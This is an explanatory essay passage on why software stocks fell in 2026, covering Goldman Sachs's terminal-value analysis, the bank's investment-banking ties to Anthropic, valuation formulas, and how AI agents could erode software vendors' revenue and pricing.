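Two people from outside the bank were more hopeful. Rick Sherlund, who runs the advisory firm Sherlund Partners, said that AI would transform software without replacing it, though companies would have to restructure around language models and agents. Sanjay Poonen, the head of the data-security company Cohesity, compared AI to a tsunami that would destroy companies unless they surfed it. His optimism is unsurprising, since he runs a software company.

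Advice to be selective is sensible, but investors need a way to select. The March report favoured companies with strong technology that were restructuring around AI, but by then nearly every software company claimed to be doing so. Snider said that share prices in an industry facing disruption tend to stabilise only when earnings do, which is easier to check. But this is difficult to apply to software in early 2026, because its earnings forecasts hadn't fallen. Investors were waiting to see whether earnings would decline at all, and they couldn't rule out a decline in later years on the basis of one good quarter.

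The Goldman Sachs strategist Peter Oppenheimer took the most bullish view, in a report dated 7 April. He said global technology shares had just had one of their weakest spells in 50 years compared with other shares. They had become cheaper than the global market relative to expected growth, and their P/E was lower than that of industrial companies or makers of everyday consumer goods. Analysts had also raised their earnings forecasts more for technology than for any other sector in 2026. Oppenheimer called this a "value opportunity".

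The timing was good for anyone who bought software shares, because IGV was near its low three days later. But the argument doesn't fully answer the fear of disruption. Oppenheimer compared prices with the growth that analysts expected. Such forecasts usually cover only the next few years, and hardly anyone was disputing them. A share can look cheap against its expected growth to 2028 and still be expensive if the business fades after 2036. Oppenheimer acknowledged this doubt, writing that investors were questioning the terminal values of such companies for the first time in a generation.

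The report also covered the whole technology sector, including chipmakers, whose sales were booming because of AI. Strong earnings across the sector are therefore weak evidence of how a company that rents out accounting software is doing. Besides disruption, Oppenheimer attributed the weak shares to investors' worries about the enormous sums that the largest technology companies were spending on data centres. In earlier booms, such as the railways, the companies that built the infrastructure often earned poor returns while others benefited. Oppenheimer's main caveat was that a shock to credit or to big technology companies' revenue could put the AI spending at risk.

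Oppenheimer argued that technology shares were cheap if the expected growth arrived, and Hammond's team showed how much of a company's value depends on growth that nobody can yet observe. The two views are compatible, but an investor who accepted both could still not know whether to buy Salesforce shares.

### Goldman's business with Anthropic

Goldman had a financial interest in Anthropic before it published the April note. Goldman Sachs' *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025) lists its growth equity arm, which buys stakes in private companies, among the significant investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. The arm invested again in the round that Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February 2026, about a week after the software rout, which valued the company at 380 billion dollars.

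On 4 May, a week after the note, Goldman and Anthropic announced they were founding a company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Its engineers will build Claude into the operations of mid-sized businesses such as community banks and regional health systems, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). In Goldman Sachs's press release (2026), Marc Nachmann, the bank's head of asset and wealth management, called the venture a "compelling investment opportunity" for clients. The first customers were to include companies the founding investment firms already owned.

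The largest piece of business came later, with Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. By June, Anthropic had picked Goldman and Morgan Stanley to lead it, The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* reported. The offering closed on 20 November and raised about 93.5 billion dollars before fees, according to Anthropic (2026), which named the two banks as lead managers among 22 underwriters. Each 1% in fees would be worth 935 million dollars to the banks as a group. The same two banks had led SpaceX's share offering that year, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reported, and SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power for 1.25 billion dollars a month.

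A bank in this position gains when investors believe that AI will take over a lot of paid work, and the April note presented that as a serious possibility. There is no evidence that the connection influenced Hammond's team, and US rules require banks to keep their research analysts apart from the staff who arrange share offerings. Goldman also had reasons to play down the threat, because software companies hire investment banks too. The connection matters most for the parts of the note that rest on judgement, such as how long the overhang will last, and less for those that readers can check with a spreadsheet, such as whether a one-point change in growth could plausibly cause a 29% loss.

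## Why does doubt about the distant future cut software valuations so much?

Anyone can check Goldman's 29% with little more than one formula. If a company's payments to its owners grow at the same rate for ever, their total present value is:

value today = C / (r − g)

C is next year's payment, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. The formula comes from adding up an endless list. Each payment is 1 + g times the one before, but it arrives a year later, so investors divide it by a further 1 + r. Its present value is therefore (1 + g)/(1 + r) times that of the payment before. As long as g is smaller than r, the present values keep shrinking and their sum is finite. (With g equal to r or larger, the company would be worth an infinite amount, so no company can grow that fast for ever.)

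A company's value depends on the gap between the discount rate, r, and the growth rate, g. If a company will pay 100 dollars next year and the discount rate is 10%, it is worth 2,000 dollars with perpetual growth of 5% and 1,667 dollars, or 17% less, with growth of 4%. With growth of 8% it is worth 5,000 dollars, and a drop to 7% cuts that by a third. Losing one point of growth cuts the value by twice the percentage in the second case because the gap starts at two points instead of five.

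If the discount rate exceeds the long-term growth rate by s percentage points, lowering growth by one point widens the gap to s + 1 and removes 1/(s + 1) of the value.

### The gaps behind Goldman's figures

Goldman's model has ten separate yearly forecasts, so it needs the formula only for P, the company's worth at the end of year ten. P is the payment in year eleven divided by r − g. A cut in long-term growth leaves the first ten payments alone, and the company as a whole loses:

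loss = terminal value's share of the total × 1/(s + 1)

(The payment in year eleven also falls by about 1%, which is small enough to ignore.)

The published summaries of Goldman's note give the terminal shares and the losses but not the gaps, which can be calculated from those figures using the formula. High-growth stocks lose 29% with a terminal share of 84%, which implies a gap of about 1.9 points. The gap is about 3.8 points for the whole index and about 4.9 for low-growth stocks.

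These gaps are calculated from the published percentages, and Goldman's own may differ, since GMT Eight describes the bank's model only as "adjusted". If a company grows at the same rate g before and after year ten, terminal value makes up ((1 + g)/(1 + r))¹⁰ of its total value, where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 9%, the three gaps give terminal shares of 84%, 70% and 63%, close to Goldman's 84%, 72% and 59%.

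High-growth stocks lose more than the index mainly because their gap is narrower. A one-point cut would lower their value by 17.5% if they kept their 84% terminal share but had the index's gap of 3.8 points, and by 25% if they kept their own gap but had the index's terminal share of 72%.

Each further cut in growth lowers a stock's value by less than the one before. For a high-growth stock, the first half-point of lost growth lowers the value by 17.5% and the next half-point by another 11.5%. A 17% fall, like that of the S&P software index by late April, therefore takes slightly less than half a point of lost growth, rather than the 0.6 points that simple scaling suggests.

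A gap of 1.9 points can't last forever, though. At a discount rate of 9%, it means growth of 7.1% a year, and a company that outgrew the economy indefinitely would eventually become larger than the economy. The textbook chapter *Closure in Valuation* therefore caps perpetual growth at the economy's growth rate. The 1.9 points are best read as shorthand for many years of fast growth after year ten, followed by slower growth.

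The formula may also overstate the loss, because growth costs money. Analysis Group's *How Does Your Business Grow?* explains that cash flow is after-tax profit minus investment, so a company that grows more slowly may be able to invest less and pay out more. For example, a company that earns 100 dollars and makes a 20% return on new investment must reinvest 25 dollars to grow 5% a year. That leaves 75 dollars for its owners, and at a 9% discount rate the company is worth 1,875 dollars. If it grows 4% a year, it reinvests only 20 dollars, pays out 80 and is worth 1,600. The loss is about 15%, compared with 20% if the payment had stayed at 75.

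A company that has run out of good projects can cut its development budget. A software company that is losing customers to an AI product can hardly do that, and it may have to spend more to keep the customers it has.

### A 2% chance each year

A company threatened by AI may lose its business altogether rather than just grow slowly, and the perpetual-growth formula does not account for that possibility. Matthews (2018) argued in *Creative Destruction and the Perpetual Growth Assumption* that disruptive innovation interrupts and reverses past growth, so terminal values based on constant growth are too high.

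Suppose that each year there is a chance h that the business disappears and leaves its owners with nothing. An investor then has to multiply each future payment by the chance that the company survives to make it. Expected payments grow by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − h) a year, which is close to 1 + g − h. The formula becomes:

value today ≈ C / (r + h − g)

A yearly risk of 2% therefore lowers value about as much as cutting growth by two points. For a high-growth stock, the gap widens from 1.9 to 3.9 points, which removes 51% of the terminal value. If the risk starts only after year ten, the whole stock loses 43% of its value. The table shows the same calculation for all three of Goldman's groups.

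| S&P 500 stocks | Implied gap, in points | Loss if long-term growth is one point lower | Loss from a 2% yearly chance of losing the business after year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth | 1.9 | 29% | 43% |
| Whole index | 3.8 | 15% | 25% |
| Low-growth | 4.9 | 10% | 17% |

A risk of 2% a year is modest. If it began in 2036, the company would still have an even chance of being in business in 2070.

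The size of the loss depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If the 2% risk applied only from year 11 to year 20 and then disappeared, a high-growth stock would lose about 14% instead of 43%. An investor who sees AI as one hard transition, like the earlier move to cloud computing, should therefore mark software down far less than one who expects a dangerous new rival every few years indefinitely. In *Valuation of Cash Flows with Time-Varying Cessation Risk*, Saha and Malkiel (2012) worked out discount rates for risks that change over time and applied them to American start-ups.

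Some specialists dislike the shortcut of adding h to the discount rate. Damodaran (2016) argues that a diversified investor's discount rate should cover only economy-wide risks to a business that keeps operating, and that the risk of an abrupt end should be estimated as a separate probability. The two methods give almost the same value here because h is already a probability. But r + h is easy to misread as the return that investors demand. If r is 9% and h is 2%, investors discount the payments they would receive if the company survives at 11%, but still expect to earn only 9% on average because some of the companies they own will fail.

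### From 35 times earnings to 20

When Ryan Hammond recorded a Goldman Sachs podcast on 11 February, software valuations had already fallen further than in the bank's April example. Hammond said that a group of software stocks had dropped from about 35 times forward earnings to about 20 in a couple of weeks. Their premium over the rest of the market, relative to earnings, had shrunk from over 100% to 20%. It looked to him as if investors had gone from pricing in growth of 15% to 20% a year to pricing in 5% to 10%.

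The reported falls in valuations and share prices are not quite consistent. A drop in the forward P/E from 35 to 20 is 43%, but Hammond put the fall in prices at about 25% since New Year and a little over 30% since October. A forward P/E can fall faster than the share price only if expected earnings rise, in this case by about 31% since New Year or 22% since October. Analysts don't raise their forecasts for a whole industry by that much in so short a time.

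Ben Snider's numbers in the bank's March report (Goldman Sachs (2026)) are easier to reconcile. He said the multiple fell from 35 in late 2025 to 22, while prices fell about 26%. That is a 37% drop in the multiple, so expected earnings must have risen by about 18%. Part of that rise is automatic, because forward earnings always cover the next twelve months. For a company growing 15% to 20% a year, they rise by about 6% in four months even if analysts don't change their forecasts. Snider said analysts had also raised their near-term forecasts, but the remaining 11% or so would be a large increase. Small differences in which companies each figure covers may account for the rest. Hammond's 35 was probably also a late-2025 figure.

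The growth ranges also need care, because Snider linked the multiple of 35 to analysts' forecasts of revenue growth in 2028, long before year eleven. If growth fell from 17.5% to 7.5% and stayed there for ten years, profits in year ten would be 59% lower than investors had hoped, a bigger drop than in the multiple. About six years of the slower growth would produce a 43% fall.

For a stock with the gap and terminal share of Goldman's high-growth group, a much smaller and later change, lowering growth by two percentage points after year ten, also cuts the multiple by 43%. The multiple could therefore have fallen this far even if investors kept their forecasts for the next ten years and became slightly less hopeful about the 2040s, although Hammond's version sounds like a collapse of confidence in the next few years.

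### One price and several unknowns

Any one of the changes in this table would cut the value of such a stock by about 43%.

| What investors revise | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Growth after year ten (g) | 2 points lower |
| Yearly chance of losing the business after year ten (h) | From zero to 2% |
| Required return in all years (r) | 1.4 points higher |
| Profits from year eleven onwards, with growth unchanged | About half as large |

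Adding h makes it even harder to tell from a share price which assumption investors changed, because only the sum r + h − g matters. They may well have changed several assumptions at once. In the March report, Snider attributed the fall in software's multiple both to lower expected growth and to doubts about whether the companies' business models would last, which amounts to a lower g and a higher h.

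Evidence other than the share price can help a little. In 2022 software shares fell partly because interest rates rose, which raises r for every company. Goldman's Gabriela Borges contrasted that fall with the one in 2026, when investors were questioning the companies' business models. The rest of the market supports this view. A general rise in required returns would have hurt the S&P 500 as a whole, but Hammond described the index as fairly calm in early February while software fell.

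The required return on software alone could still have risen. If Damodaran is right about diversified investors, they have no reason to demand a higher return for a risk specific to one industry, and the doubts about AI should show up in g or h. But many holders of software shares in early 2026 were far from diversified, because the sector had been so popular. Hammond thought investors were changing their portfolios first and leaving the harder questions for later. Investors who sold that way had probably not estimated a new growth rate for the 2040s.

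Bond yields are a poor guide to the required return on shares. In *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) split changes in long-term interest rates into three parts: expected growth, uncertainty, and pure discounting, which is how much people discount the future. Only pure discounting passes fully into share valuations. When people become more uncertain, interest rates fall but the extra return they demand on shares rises, so a software company's required return, r, could go up in a month when bond yields went down. Gormsen and Lazarus attribute only about 35% of the fall in US interest rates since 1990 to pure discounting.

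Growth stocks can also fall the most when investors become more wary of risk, even without any news about those companies. In Wachter and Lettau's (2005) model, from *Why is Long-Horizon Equity Less Risky?*, growth stocks respond more than others to changes in the reward investors demand for bearing risk, because their payments lie further off. Software's large fall relative to the market is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The simultaneous share-price falls at legal publishers and advertising groups are better evidence, since investors had not priced all of those companies for fast growth.

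### Why good results don't settle it

Software companies were earning more than ever while their shares fell. Snider reported double-digit earnings growth for the last quarter of 2025 and record profit margins, about twice those of the rest of the market.

These results covered a tiny part of what shareholders own. In a high-growth stock with a gap of 1.9 points, next year's entire payment makes up less than 2% of the value. If a company earned and paid out 10% more than expected for one quarter, and nothing else changed, its shares would be worth about 0.04% more.

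Share prices jump by far more than that on good results because investors treat those results as a sign of later profits. If profits turn out 10% higher this year and in every later year, the company is worth 10% more. Investors who fear AI doubt that this year's profits are still a sign of what the company will earn in 2040.

Investors had some reason for doubt even before AI agents appeared. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) compares the value of the whole market with the price of the next year's dividends alone. It finds that investors can predict dividends very well over the coming year, but far less well beyond it. When distant dividends become expensive relative to near ones, the likely causes are a lower discount rate or too much excitement about long-term growth. The results support betting against the market at such times.

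A yearly risk of 2% would also be very hard to spot. Even if it applied already, an investor who watched ten software companies for one year, or one company for ten years, would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures. A long run of good results makes a high risk less likely, but investors can't easily use it to distinguish a 2% risk from zero, and that difference is worth 43% of the share price.

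### Is terminal value just guesswork?

An analyst can get almost any terminal value by adjusting the inputs. In a case study in *The Validity of Company Valuation Using Discounted Cash Flow Methods* (2010), raising the discount rate by one point and lowering perpetual growth by half a point cut the calculated share price by more than 19%. Both changes are small enough that analysts would be unlikely to dispute them. If the model is that flexible, Goldman's 29% may reflect the model's inputs more than the stocks' prospects.

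Some analysts avoid the growth formula by assuming that the company will sell for a multiple of its earnings at the end of year ten, but that multiple still depends on a guess about growth. A price of 30 times next year's cash flow implies a gap of 3.3 points between the discount rate and the growth rate. If the analyst copies the multiple from today's market, a fall from 35 to 20 cuts the terminal value by 43%, even if the analyst has learned nothing new about year ten. CFA Institute's *Rethinking Exit Multiples in High-Growth Company Valuations* (2026) recommends deriving the multiple from explicit assumptions about growth, returns and discount rates.

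In *Terminal Value Ate My DCF*, Damodaran (2016) accepts that terminal value makes up most of a company's valuation, especially for a growth company that pays out little in its early years. Damodaran denies that this is a flaw and is more suspicious of valuations in which terminal value is a smaller share.

A rough calculation that assumes no discount rate or terminal growth rate supports this. If a company trades at 35 times next year's earnings, increases its earnings by 17.5% a year and pays them all out, its shareholders would receive 23 times next year's earnings over ten years. That is about a third less than the share price, even before discounting for the wait, so the rest of the price must be for profits after year ten.

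The objection does hold against precise figures. If the true gap for high-growth stocks were 3 points, a one-point cut in growth would lower their value by 21%, and if it were 1.2 points, the drop would be 38%. Goldman's 29% is a reasonable middle value, but the true figure could be well above or below it.

### How long is a share?

Economists have also estimated the sensitivity from companies' accounts and from actual share prices. They borrow a measure from the bond market. A bond's duration is the average time until its payments arrive, with each payment weighted by its part of the bond's present value. It gives a quick estimate of how the price responds to the required return:

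percentage change in price ≈ −D / (1 + r) × change in r

D is the duration in years. Duration is harder to calculate for shares than for bonds, because share payments have no end date and nobody fixes the amounts in advance. Dechow, Sloan and Soliman (2004), in *Implied Equity Duration*, dealt with this by splitting the future at year ten, as Goldman later did. They used each company's accounts to forecast ten years of payments, assuming that unusual growth and profitability fade towards the average. They treated the part of the share price that these payments could not explain as the value of level payments from year eleven onwards.

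The study's two examples come from 1999. Cash expected in the first ten years accounted for 64% of Alaska Air's share price, and the duration was 10 years. Amazon was losing money, and its shareholders were forecast to put in more cash than they took out over the first ten years, so later profits had to account for 121% of the price. Its duration was 23 years. At the study's discount rate of 12%, a one-point rise in the required return would cut Alaska Air's price by about 9% and Amazon's by 21%. The average duration for US companies between 1961 and 1999 was 15.1 years, and shares with longer durations tended to be more volatile.

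This method relies on the share price, so it can't fully answer the objection that it is guesswork. Gormsen and Lazarus instead measured how far US share prices moved when the pure discounting part of interest rates changed. They estimated a duration of about 20 years for the whole market, which they consider a likely minimum. At that duration, a one-point rise in r would cut share prices by about 20%. The gap of 3.8 points implied by Goldman's figures for the index gives a fall of 21% for the same rise. The two estimates have almost nothing in common except the stock market, so their agreement is encouraging.

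However, Walter and Weber (2024), in *Is there a cash-flow timing premium?*, point out that duration rises both when payments lie further in the future and when investors accept a lower return. If two companies have the same expected payments, the higher-priced one has the longer duration. Software shares may have been fragile at the end of 2025 partly because investors had bid them up so far.

Researchers disagree about whether investors generally accept lower returns on distant profits. In *Duration-Driven Returns*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023) studied contracts on single companies' future dividends and found that, after adjusting for market risk, near dividends earned more than distant ones. Walter and Weber measured payment timing without using market prices and found no overall difference in average returns between companies that pay early and those that pay late. If the first result applies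 to software, some of the sector's narrow gap came from a low r, and investors could raise r without changing their profit forecasts for any company.

Long duration protected growth companies early in the pandemic because lockdowns mainly threatened the next year or two of payments. *Implied Equity Duration* (Dechow, Erhard and colleagues, 2021) found that companies with short durations suffered more in early 2020. By the formula, a high-growth stock that misses a whole year's payment loses under 2% of its value, while a low-growth one loses 4% or 5%. Software's long wait for profits left it exposed in 2026, when investors came to doubt the later years.

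A stock also becomes less sensitive to cuts in growth forecasts after its price falls. If the gap between a high-growth stock's discount rate and its long-term growth rate widens from 1.9 to 3.9 points, the price drops 43% and terminal value's share of it falls from 84% to 72%. Another one-point cut in long-term growth would then lower the price by about 15%, half as much as before.

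## How could AI reduce a software company's long-run profits?

Investors who cut a software company's expected growth rate or added a yearly risk of failure in 2026 mostly reasoned from what AI agents can do, which is far more than a year or two earlier. The research group METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts this figure at four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026, though the second figure is slightly beyond the range in which METR's estimates are reliable. At an 80% success rate, the April model's figure drops to about three hours. METR has not added newer models, but if the trend held, the best agents can now complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week.

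Agents can also build whole applications. In a test called Vibe Code Bench, an agent gets a short description of a web application and up to five hours to build it. Recent models score between 86% and 92% on whether the application's functions work, though the test doesn't cover security or upkeep. Over 12 days in the autumn of 2026, an open-source project called the Craft suite produced 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications modelled on Photoshop, Excel, AutoCAD and other well-known products. At least 61% of the recorded changes list an AI co-author. According to the project's own roadmaps, the typical application is only about half ready for real work.

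### Customers build their own tools

A company that needs a project board can subscribe to one, or its staff can build one with an agent. Malo and colleagues list what each choice costs one customer, for one kind of work, over T months:

cost of buying = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) + I + A + S

Each p is a month's subscription. I is the cost of connecting the product to the customer's other systems, A is the cost of administering it, and S is the cost of being locked in to the vendor. Building has more terms:

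cost of building = B + V + M + (h₁ + m₁) + … + (h_T + m_T) + λF

B is the cost of writing the software and V is the cost of verifying that it works, both including any AI charges. M is the cost of migrating from the old product. Each h is the cost of a month's hosting, plus model charges if the tool needs AI to run, and each m is the cost of a month's maintenance. λF is the expected cost of failures. Building makes sense if its cost, plus an adjustment Δ, is lower than the cost of buying. Δ covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, and can favour either building or buying.

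Agents clearly lower B, but their effect on verification, maintenance and failures is less certain. Malo and colleagues cite a physicist who, while supervising a coding agent, found an invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A customer who knows the work well can catch such errors cheaply, but other customers may have to pay an expert to find them.

Suppose a company pays 20 dollars a month for each of 200 software users, or 144,000 dollars over three years. Integration, administration and lock-in add 21,000 dollars, bringing the total cost of buying to 165,000 dollars. The table gives invented costs for building a replacement.

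| Cost over three years, in dollars | People write the code | Agents cut the cost of writing by 90% | Agents also cut maintenance by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (B) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Verification and migration (V + M) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Hosting (h) | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Maintenance (m) | 216,000 | 216,000 | 86,000 |
| Expected failures (λF) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
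| Total | 384,000 | 294,000 | 164,000 |

Even when coding is nearly free, the company's own tool costs much more than the subscription. It becomes slightly cheaper only when agents also do most of the upkeep.

David Klotz's *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues against the "SaaSpocalypse" by citing a common rule of thumb that 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after its initial development, from running, maintaining, extending and retiring it. If agents made development free, the total would therefore fall by only 20% to 40%. A vendor spreads the remaining costs over thousands of customers, while a company that builds its own tool pays all of them. That company also has to prove that the tool complies with any relevant rules, such as the EU's requirements for banks' IT systems, and it is liable if the tool breaks them. Suppliers of coding agents disclaim responsibility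 for the code.

The rule of thumb comes from books published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all the maintenance. Klotz accepts that agents have begun to reduce those costs too, by monitoring programs and fixing bugs, but expects security oversight, quality control and adaptation to new needs to remain human work. That was a reasonable view in May 2026, but it isn't a sound basis for a forecast for 2040. A customer may also need to maintain much less than the vendor does. Someone who uses an image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds doesn't need its several hundred other features.

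The compliance argument looks sturdier, because it depends on who bears the blame and not on how well agents write code.

Vendors can earn less even if customers don't build their own software. If the company in the example could build its tool for 120,000 dollars, it could ask the vendor to match that, which would mean cutting the subscription price by almost a third. Some customers could also skip the application and give a narrow task, such as rewording a text, to a general AI assistant they already pay for.

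The software company Lucid looked at commercial products before building an internal tool for researching customer accounts. According to a published account that Malo and colleagues summarise, the project brought usage charges, code reviews, security checks and uncertainty about maintenance. Most businesses would find such a project harder than a software company does.

### Cheaper code helps rivals too

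A start-up can use the same agents to build a project board and sell it or give it away. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly. Their automated screening left 575 projects, a third of them created since coding agents arrived in February 2025. Probably fewer than 575 are usable alternatives, since some matches rely on keywords.

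Agents may also make it easier to leave a supplier. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that setting up an agent for a particular job costs almost nothing, so a company can replace it with a competitor's agent at any time. This is plausible for agents but less so for a program that holds ten years of customer records. Klotz expects AI features to tie customers more closely to such products because the features adapt to each customer's data and ways of working.

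Existing vendors can buy the same coding agents as everyone else. If agents halved the average software company's development costs, from 16 to 8 cents of each dollar of sales, and prices held, its operating profit would rise from 33 cents to 41. But competitors' costs would fall too. If competition then pushed prices down by 8%, customers would get the entire saving. If prices fell by 20%, the profit on what used to be a dollar of sales would drop to 21 cents, more than a third below the original 33.

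Klotz thinks vendors will probably spend the savings on better features instead of cutting prices. That protects a vendor only if its competitors can't quickly add the same features.

Even with a good product, a start-up also has to find customers, satisfy their security departments and provide support when something breaks. Software companies spend more on selling and administration than on development. In a KeyBanc Capital Markets survey, software companies built around AI grew faster in 2025 than those that had added AI to existing products, but their median operating margin before depreciation was −12%, according to EconoTimes' *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins* (2026). Such companies can still take customers as long as investors keep covering their losses.

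The older companies sell their own AI products. Salesforce's Agentforce reached $1.2 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first half of 2026, while the company's core growth slowed to single digits, according to Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* (2026). Agentforce's revenue is about 3% of Salesforce's sales in its last fiscal year, so it would have to grow for years to offset a serious decline elsewhere.

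### Fewer users, fewer seats

Even a customer that doesn't want to switch products may need fewer licences. Suppose a company rents 1,000 seats at 100 dollars each per month, which brings the vendor 1.2 million dollars a year. If AI agents take over part of the work and the company renews only 700 seats, the vendor loses 360,000 dollars in annual revenue.

To recover the lost revenue from the remaining seats, the vendor would have to raise the price per seat by 43%, to about 143 dollars a month. The increase is larger than the 30% cut in seats because it is spread over fewer seats. The higher price would also encourage the customer to remove more of them.

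Alternatively, the vendor could charge for what the agents do. If each of the 300 missing users had handled 400 tasks a month, agents now handle 120,000, and a fee of 25 cents per task would restore the lost revenue but not quite all the profit. If a human user costs the vendor 20 dollars a month to serve and an AI model costs it 10 cents per task, the vendor must charge 30 cents per task to earn the same gross profit as before. Even then, its overall gross margin falls from 80% to about 75%.

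The customer could easily afford either fee. If each of the 300 people cost 80,000 dollars a year to employ, the customer would save 24 million dollars a year, and the 360,000 dollars the vendor lost would be 1.5% of that. A vendor whose own agent does the work might even charge much more than it used to earn from seats. *The Headless Firm* calls this a change from selling tools to people to selling results to companies. But other companies can supply an agent too, and competition will determine how much of the 24 million any of them can charge.

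Vendors have begun to charge for usage, though few have stopped charging by the seat. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined the public pricing of 75 AI and cloud products in September 2026 and found that established vendors mostly kept per-seat pricing and added a usage charge. GitHub, for example, sells its coding assistant by the seat with a monthly allowance of AI requests, and heavy users pay more. In September, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, announced new usage charges on top of its subscriptions, most of which it will start billing on 3 December. The new charges cover AI credits, steps in automated workflows and some customer requests that an AI agent resolves alone, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*.

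HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers exchange seats for credits, according to Octopus Intelligence's *Saas Platform Seats Are Not Dying. The Margin Is*. IT Brew's *In 2026, IT pros managed a blur of AI pricing* (2026) cites research by the investment firm Iconiq, which found that consumption-based pricing rose from 35% to 42% in the second quarter of 2026. Seat-based and outcome-based pricing also became more common, so many vendors must be using several methods at once.

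Charging for results is harder. The customer-service company Intercom charges 99 cents for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves, but Gupta found no product outside customer service priced this way. Buyer and seller can both check whether a customer's question was resolved, but they would find it harder to agree on whether an agent had improved a sales forecast.

Usage fees can bring revenue back to its earlier level, but that revenue is less predictable. A customer with 1,000 seats owes the same sum every month until the contract ends, while a customer who pays per task can spend less next week by running the agent less often.

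### When nobody opens the application

In August 2026, Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which lets salespeople look up customer records and check on deals by typing requests to Claude, as Capelouto reported in *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot* (2026). A salesperson who works this way may rarely open Salesforce itself, leaving it as a database that an AI agent queries in the background.

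Much of a software company's hold on its customers comes from users' familiarity with its interface. If those users work only through an AI agent such as Claude, they would hardly notice if their employer moved its records to a cheaper database, and the vendor would have no interface in which to show them new features. The agent's supplier gets the users' attention and perhaps, in time, a larger share of the customer's budget.

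Most vendors have nevertheless given outside agents access to their software, because they fear that customers will otherwise go to companies built around AI. They typically provide access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. In April 2026, Salesforce made its data, workflows and actions available to any agent that uses the standard, according to Techzine (2026).

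Several vendors also want to charge for agent access. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* points out that a single agent can send a program thousands of requests a day without adding a seat. In May, ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' IT support and internal requests, opened 20 years of customers' workflows and business rules to outside agents, and it will charge for each operation an agent completes. Carey (2026) reports in *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* that the chief executive of Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, sees agent access as a significant source of income.

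SAP, the German company whose software runs accounting, purchasing and production at many large firms, went further. Its April policy bars outside agents from planning and carrying out their own series of requests unless they use a route SAP has endorsed. According to Techzine, customers who want an agent to understand how their data fits together must send it through SAP's assistant, Joule, and so pay for the reasoning of two AI systems. They can instead use a gateway that charges per request, but it supplies only the data. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* calls the gateway a metered product and advises customers to push back.

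SAP (2026) denies that it is closing its system. It told customers that they could use any outside AI platform that connects through an endorsed route. It said it needed the rules because AI traffic was growing several times faster than human activity and could overload its systems. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reports that in October SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, described the strategy as open, with full access for other companies' agents through a gateway. SAP could give every agent access this way and still charge for each visit.

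SAP has won this kind of argument before. In 2017 a British judge ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed it over 54 million pounds because people using Salesforce had indirectly accessed SAP data without the right licences. The case suggests that a vendor with strong contracts can charge for indirect access for a while. But the ruling upset other large customers, and SAP introduced a new licence the following year as a compromise.

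How much a vendor can charge in the long run probably depends on who owns the data. Salesforce and SAP mainly store records that belong to their customers, and SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has said that customers won't have to pay for access to their own data. S&P Global and Moody's sell data that customers don't have. Capelouto argues that proprietary data makes these companies valuable, whatever happens to their websites, and that nobody can reproduce S&P's financial database by asking an agent to write an app. If so, the legal and financial data companies whose shares fell sharply in February had better protection than many software companies.

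Data companies still have to decide how to charge for searches by AI agents. One analyst using agents can run many times more searches than before, so a fee per analyst no longer reflects use. Moody's charges customers according to how much it expects them to use, while FactSet and S&P Global told Capelouto that their pricing was still evolving. The customer also pays the AI company for processing each search, which leaves less for the owner of the data. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, avoids the pricing problem by giving agents free access, because it earns money only when someone is hired.

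### The bill for AI models

An AI feature, unlike an ordinary program, costs the vendor money every time someone uses it, because the vendor has to run a model or pay an AI company to run one. The design-software company Figma's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of delivering its product, fell from about 92% to 86% during 2025. Fortune (2026) attributes the drop to the cost of running AI at scale.

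At the average software company, an extra six cents of costs would cut operating profit by 18% unless the company saved money elsewhere.

Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, has the same problem. Its finance chief, Jeff Hoffmeister, said the gross margin on subscriptions fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because of spending on its AI assistant, Sidekick, according to The Daily Upside's *Shopify Stock Dives After Revenue and Gross Merchandise Volume Come Up Short*. Morningstar's *Shopify Squeezed by AI Compute Costs, Pre-Holiday Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) reported that the company expected fourth-quarter revenue to grow by a little over 30% and gross profit to grow more slowly. Hoffmeister argued that Sidekick attracts merchants and helps them sell more, which would make part of the cost an investment.

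The price of a given level of AI ability has also dropped fast. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the problems in a coding test called Aider cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. Models that anyone can download and run put further pressure on prices. In October 2026 Meta released one that runs on two desktop computers, and Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that such models limit what AI companies can charge even if few customers use them. A software vendor that can switch to a free model is better able to resist an AI company's price increases.

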